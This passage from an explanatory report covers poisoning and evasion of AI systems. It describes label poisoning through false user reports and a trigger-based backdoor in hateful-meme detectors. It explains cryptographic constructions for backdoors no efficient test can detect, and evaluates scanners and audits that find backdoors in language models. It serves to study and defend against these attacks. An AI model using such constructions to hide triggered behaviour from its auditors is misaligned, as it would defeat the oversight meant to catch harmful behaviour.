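The automatic judge's errors add further uncertainty. People agreed that the meaning was still harmful in 83.8% of a sample of apparent successes, which would reduce the average from 80.3% to about 67%. But the judge also rejected many rewrites that people considered harmful. Jian and colleagues call their result a conservative lower bound, which would be true only if the judge wrongly rejected more rewrites than it wrongly approved in the full results. Their sample cannot show whether it did, because they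 drew equal numbers of approved and rejected rewrites before removing those that the moderator had caught.

The test also contained no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked every unusual phrase would have scored very well, even though it would frustrate real users by blocking many harmless posts.

### False reports and corrupted labels

All these changes leave the moderation model intact, but hostile users may be able to change the model too if the platform retrains it on user reports. Suppose 200 comments in the training data contain a phrase that a minority community uses about itself, and 20 of them are abusive. A classifier that relied on the phrase alone would estimate a 10% chance of abuse. If a hostile group reports 90 of the harmless comments and the platform accepts the reports as labels, the estimate rises to 110/200, or 55%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would then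 block every comment containing the phrase.

In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), a volunteer moderator suggested that online communities could correct a model by marking posts it had wrongly flagged as hateful. She added that this would also let bad actors feed the model false data, for instance by marking hateful posts as acceptable.

Some users file false reports. A participant in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts, recalled trolls on sites such as Reddit working together to get other users suspended. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes false complaints made to WAM!, a project that handled reports of harassment. But most reports may be honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reported posts on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer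 site where human inspectors checked each report, very likely broke the rules.

A false report that gets someone suspended abuses the reporting system, but it becomes data poisoning only if the platform trains a model on it. None of these accounts includes evidence that this happened. Human checks like those at Yahoo Answers would also remove many false labels before training.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, is an early example of hostile users manipulating a system that learns from them. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. A moderation filter that learned from unchecked user feedback would have a similar weakness.

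### A backdoor in hateful-meme detectors

Attackers can also use corrupted labels to plant a backdoor. In *Meme Trojan*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this to detectors that judge a meme's picture and text together. They added a small visual trigger to 1% of the training memes, between 30 and 85 depending on the dataset, and labelled these as not hateful. They assumed that the attacker contributes to a public dataset but does not control the training.

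The trigger worked on six detectors. When software extracted the text from each meme, as it would on a platform, the detectors classified these shares of memes with the trigger as not hateful:

| Source of the memes | Passed with the trigger | Accuracy on ordinary memes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 83–97% | 60–65% |
| Reddit | 48–55% | 69–72% |
| Twitter | 56–67% | 80–87% |

The main results do not include an unpoisoned detector, so the attack's effect is hard to judge. A weak detector misses many hateful memes even without the trigger, and each miss would count as a success for the attack. This matters most for the Facebook dataset, where about 62% of the memes are not hateful. A detector that labeled every meme harmless would be about as accurate there as the detectors tested, so the attack's high success rate on that dataset may partly reflect poor detectors rather than a strong backdoor.

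### Evidence from deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems is much stronger for evasion than for poisoning. The tests of simple image changes and illusions included commercial services that any developer can buy, and the Chinese posts had escaped real moderation before the researchers collected them. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, November 2026) reported that six commercial services let through image files that showed viewers something different from what the software read, and that a major social media platform had confirmed the flaw.

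A test of a commercial service does not show how often a post would stay online, because a platform may combine the service with hash matching, user reports and reviewers, or restrict accounts that repeatedly upload suspicious material. Alecci and colleagues recommend this kind of layered system, with human review for uncertain or high-risk cases.

The poisoned meme detectors were research models, and the moderator who warned about false labels did not describe an actual incident. Outsiders can test for evasion by submitting altered images to a service. To show that false reports had changed a platform's model, they would need its training labels and an earlier version of the model, which platforms rarely share.

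## Why a poisoned model passes ordinary tests, and what can find it

Hospitals, banks and platforms that buy a model rarely see its training data, so they tend to judge it by its benchmark scores. Poisoning barely changed those scores in the experiments on medical misinformation and backdoored agents. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that answers about 88% of ordinary test questions correctly with or without a backdoor. The backdoored version accepts nearly every wrong suggestion from the user when the question begins with a certain phrase.

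### Averages, missing triggers and corrupted tests

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a few extra errors hardly change it. Suppose poisoning makes a model fail 10 questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly, on a medical benchmark with 1,273 questions:

fall in accuracy = 10 / 1,273 = 0.8 percentage points

The benchmark is only a sample of the questions that someone could ask, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a model with 40% accuracy:

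standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,273) = 1.4 percentage points

The drop in score is smaller than the score's ordinary uncertainty. A developer with a clean version of the model could compare the two question by question, which removes the variation between samples. But two clean models trained with different random seeds also disagree on some questions, so ten changed answers might not stand out.

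Even a perfect test result leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = about 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

A model that passes all 3,000 tests could still fail once in every 1,000 uses, or 50 times a day in a system that handles 50,000 daily cases. Lowering that upper limit to once in every 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests.

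This limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a trigger occurs in one in every million ordinary prompts, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of containing it. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident, and then no number of ordinary prompts will activate the backdoor.

Sometimes the test contains the same poison as the training data, because developers often set aside part of one dataset for validation. Take the comments that a hostile group falsely reported, where 110 of 200 carried the label "abusive" but only 20 deserved it. Validation comments from the same source would have wrong labels in the same proportion, which would distort the scores of two simple classifiers:

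| Classifier | Accuracy on the corrupted labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks every comment with the phrase | 55% | 10% |
| Allows every comment with the phrase | 45% | 90% |

A developer who relied on the corrupted test would choose the worse classifier. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends keeping training and evaluation data separate, but if both come from the same source, both can still contain that source's errors.

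### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

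"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs cover testers with two levels of access.

If the tester can only submit inputs and observe the answers, the attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key:

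1. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether the signature fits the message.
3. If it fits, this component overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the original model decides.
4. To activate the backdoor, the attacker computes the right signature for an application and writes it into the less important digits.

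Valid signatures are far too rare to find by chance. If one in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss them all. Someone who has seen many altered applications still cannot produce a new one. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. But an expert who could read the model's parameters might notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

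The stronger result concerns a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a particular type of simple network:

h(x) = the sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) over all i

Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. A dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

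Detecting this would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which the proof assumes no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, which relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard to solve. With both constructions, unlike the signature method, anyone who obtains one original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to find the key, then use it on any input.

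Unlike in these networks, training a language model changes nearly all its parameters, and the proof does not show whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers would survive such training. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether one backdoor could be both invisible to a tester with full access and impossible for others to copy.

They examined several remedies. Further training is unreliable, because an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under ordinary training steps. Averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of an input can neutralise small alterations, but a trainer who knows the amount of noise can design a larger alteration. A bank could demand mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

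The attacker in these results trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data alone could produce such a backdoor, and Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule too complex for the defender to learn this way.

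Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and lists of 16 numbers. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. Under a complex rule that combined all 16 numbers, both sides' models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new lists.

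The proof is of limited use to a bank because the bank needs examples of the trigger. These usually come from an investigation after an incident or from specialists who try to provoke bad behaviour in the model. The proof also does not show how to tell whether a model has a backdoor, and it does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised using a secret key.

### Reconstructing triggers from memorised text

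Ordinary malware scanners do not find backdoors of this kind. They look for malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, but a poisoned model's hidden behaviour is in its learned weights (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner for language models that needs only the model's files. The user does not have to know the trigger, the harmful behaviour or the training data, and does not need a clean model for comparison. The scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

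1. The program gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, often including pieces of its training data. The program repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It splits these strings into possible triggers, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
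4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour strongly.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor, and lower values are more suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention here is the weight the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular response. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

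The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner did not need the complete trigger, because fragments often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

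The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, calculated the same way as for the 3,000 tests. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made it answer unrelated questions in similar ways. The test used the measure for fixed sentences, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for insecure code.

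False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored. A scanner that detected 88% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

Among the five missed models with a fixed output, the trigger never appeared among the recurring strings in two. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their study concentrates on fixed triggers, so a backdoor that responds to a subject or situation could escape detection. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger, which would make fragments of the trigger useless for detection.

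The amount of poison probably helped too. Half the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the hostile sentence), so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. They might memorise it much less strongly from a few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained backdoors with the trigger in only about 5% of examples. When they applied the scanner's method to one of these backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

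### ToxScreen's collection of backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for comparing detection methods. They were made from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model obey harmful requests or classify them as safe, while others made its answers negative in general or only about one public figure. The triggers included a single word, a phrase, a writing style and a subject. For most models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

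The defender in these tests has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger. The Microsoft scanner requires less than this. An auditor worried about harmful requests would know what to test for, but a bank might not think to check whether a model disparages a particular person.

The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct an input that produces the behaviour never found the planted trigger.

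These tests made the defender's task easier because the trigger was always among the candidates and the researchers inserted each candidate at the position used in training. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million attempts, and testing every ordered pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

Some high-ranking candidates were not planted triggers. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger overcame refusals 97% of the time, but half the other candidates did so at least 53% of the time. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label from unsafe to safe, so ranking first did little to distinguish the trigger. In another model, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easily manipulated is suspicious in itself, but an auditor could not conclude from this that someone had poisoned it.

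To separate planted triggers from other effective strings, they used a second signal inside the model. The quantity σ₁ measures how strongly small input changes affect the way the parameters control a behaviour such as refusal. For each candidate c, they calculated:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should give a low ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30% removed most of the misleading strings and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the study gives no overall false-alarm rate, and its description of the method sets the ratio limit at 0.70 instead of 0.80. It is unclear how well either limit would work on new models.

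Triggers based on meaning were harder to identify. A backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so the search could reveal the kind of trigger but not the exact one. When the trigger was the mention of a public figure, Hughes and colleagues considered the attack invisible to anyone who did not already suspect that person was the target. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the triggering meaning from a known harmful action. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

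The poisoned models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of clean models, but their scores on one ordinary benchmark, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10 points. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell when the backdoor removed refusals and rose when it made answers negative. A defender would need a clean model with the same fine-tuning to notice such a shift, and the study assumes defenders do not have one.

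An attacker can also try to keep a model's behaviour on clean inputs close to that of the original. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary poisoning. The method roughly doubled the computing needed and ruined the 8-billion-parameter model.

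### Provenance records and the 2025 guidance

Trigger searches cannot find false vaccine claims, because the model can repeat them without one. Institutions therefore also need to know where the training data came from. The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners published guidance, *AI Data Security*, that deals mainly with the origin of data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends that guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

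The guidance advises organisations to record where their data came from and every later change in a log that nobody can rewrite. Whoever changes the data should digitally sign the new version. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate, and stop and investigate if the check fails. Buyers should ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. For images collected from the web, a developer could accept a caption only if many separate websites pair it with the same picture.

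The guidance gives no figures for how much poisoning these measures prevent. Content hashes reliably reveal changed files, but a signed record of a false article proves only that the article hasn't changed. A supplier can also honestly certify a dataset that contains undiscovered poison. The records are most useful after someone notices a problem, because they help trace the bad data and identify other models trained on it. Hu and colleagues argue that developers of AI agents should treat the origin of pretraining text as part of their security, since factual-sounding poison is harder to filter out than fake conversations.

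The guidance suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. This advice now looks weaker, because in the 250-document experiment five months later, adding clean data did not stop a simple backdoor. It may still help against false facts.

### Tests on the decisions at stake

A hospital can make ordinary poisoning easier to detect by testing the decisions for which it will use the model. Suppose the ten failures on the medical benchmark all concern one drug, which appears in 50 of the questions. If the model would otherwise have answered 40% of these correctly, its accuracy on them falls by half:

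- Fall in accuracy: 10 / 50 = 20 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 6.9 percentage points

The same ten errors now produce a fall almost three times the standard error. The vaccine experiment supports this approach, because its reviewers found harm that general benchmarks had missed. The hospital should write the questions itself and take the answers from a source that did not supply the training data.

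Such tests can miss a backdoor if nobody includes the trigger. They also cover only the subjects that the hospital chooses, and an attacker may pick a drug that it left out.

### Comparison with a second model

An institution can compare a model's answers with those of a second model, as long as the same poisoned data did not affect both, for instance through a shared foundation model. The NSA guidance recommends combining several distinct models so that the sound ones can outvote a poisoned one, but it reports no test of this.

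Comparing two models' answers can create a lot of work. If two sound models disagree on 10% of cases, a hospital with 10,000 cases would have to review 1,000 of them. Poisoning that affected one case in 1,000 would account for only about ten of those reviews.

Haselhorst and colleagues measured how much it helps to compare the models' internal activations, the intermediate values a network computes. They took a public model they presumed was clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts were unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learned the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models' activations differed.

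Each ranking received a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ten highest-ranked groups were the ones most relevant to the backdoor, in the best order. Random rankings scored 0.01 to 0.02. Across eight backdoored models, the method scored 0.30 to 0.74 when it compared the direction of the activations. The method worked even when the list contained only prompts related to the trigger, because those prompts also produced larger differences.

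The researchers had made sure the list included a few groups close to the triggers, which they expected any large collection of prompts to contain. The method also only ranks the groups, and a clean model would have ten highest-ranked groups too, so someone must still decide whether they reveal anything harmful. The method also requires the suspect model's internal values, which customers of a commercial chatbot normally cannot obtain.

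### Monitoring and human review

After deployment, an institution can watch for unusual inputs, changes in the model's answers and rising error rates. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested software that scans incoming prompts on backdoor triggers, using 100 prompts for each combination of scanner and trigger, and found that it did poorly. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters, but the scanners caught almost none of the triggers made of inserted words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in research towards triggers that blend into legitimate requests, which would be even harder to filter.

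Checking the answers has shown more benefit, since the knowledge-graph program caught most harmful medical passages, though with many false alarms.

Error rates reveal a small effect only slowly. Suppose a diagnostic model normally makes mistakes in 5% of cases and poisoning raises this to 5.5%. The number of cases needed for an even chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided), is:

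n = 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.645 / 0.005)² = about 5,100

A hospital with 20 such cases a day would need more than eight months, even if it learned every patient's correct diagnosis immediately.

According to the NSA guidance, a slow decline in performance probably means data drift, in which the inputs gradually come to differ from the training data, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. An institution relying on this rule could mistake drift for an attack, or miss a real attack. The guidance's own examples of drift include a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would cause a sudden change without any attacker. An attacker could add a few poisoned records at a time, and a backdoor causes no change at all until someone uses the trigger.

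Human review has measurably helped in some settings, but the benefit varies widely, as it did among the radiologists who looked for manipulated mammograms. Random checks are likely to miss a rare problem. If poisoning affects one decision in 1,000, a reviewer who examines 100 random decisions has a 9.5% chance of seeing an affected one. Reviewers will probably find more if they focus on decisions that could cause serious harm and on cases where independent models disagree, and if they form their own judgement before seeing the model's answer.
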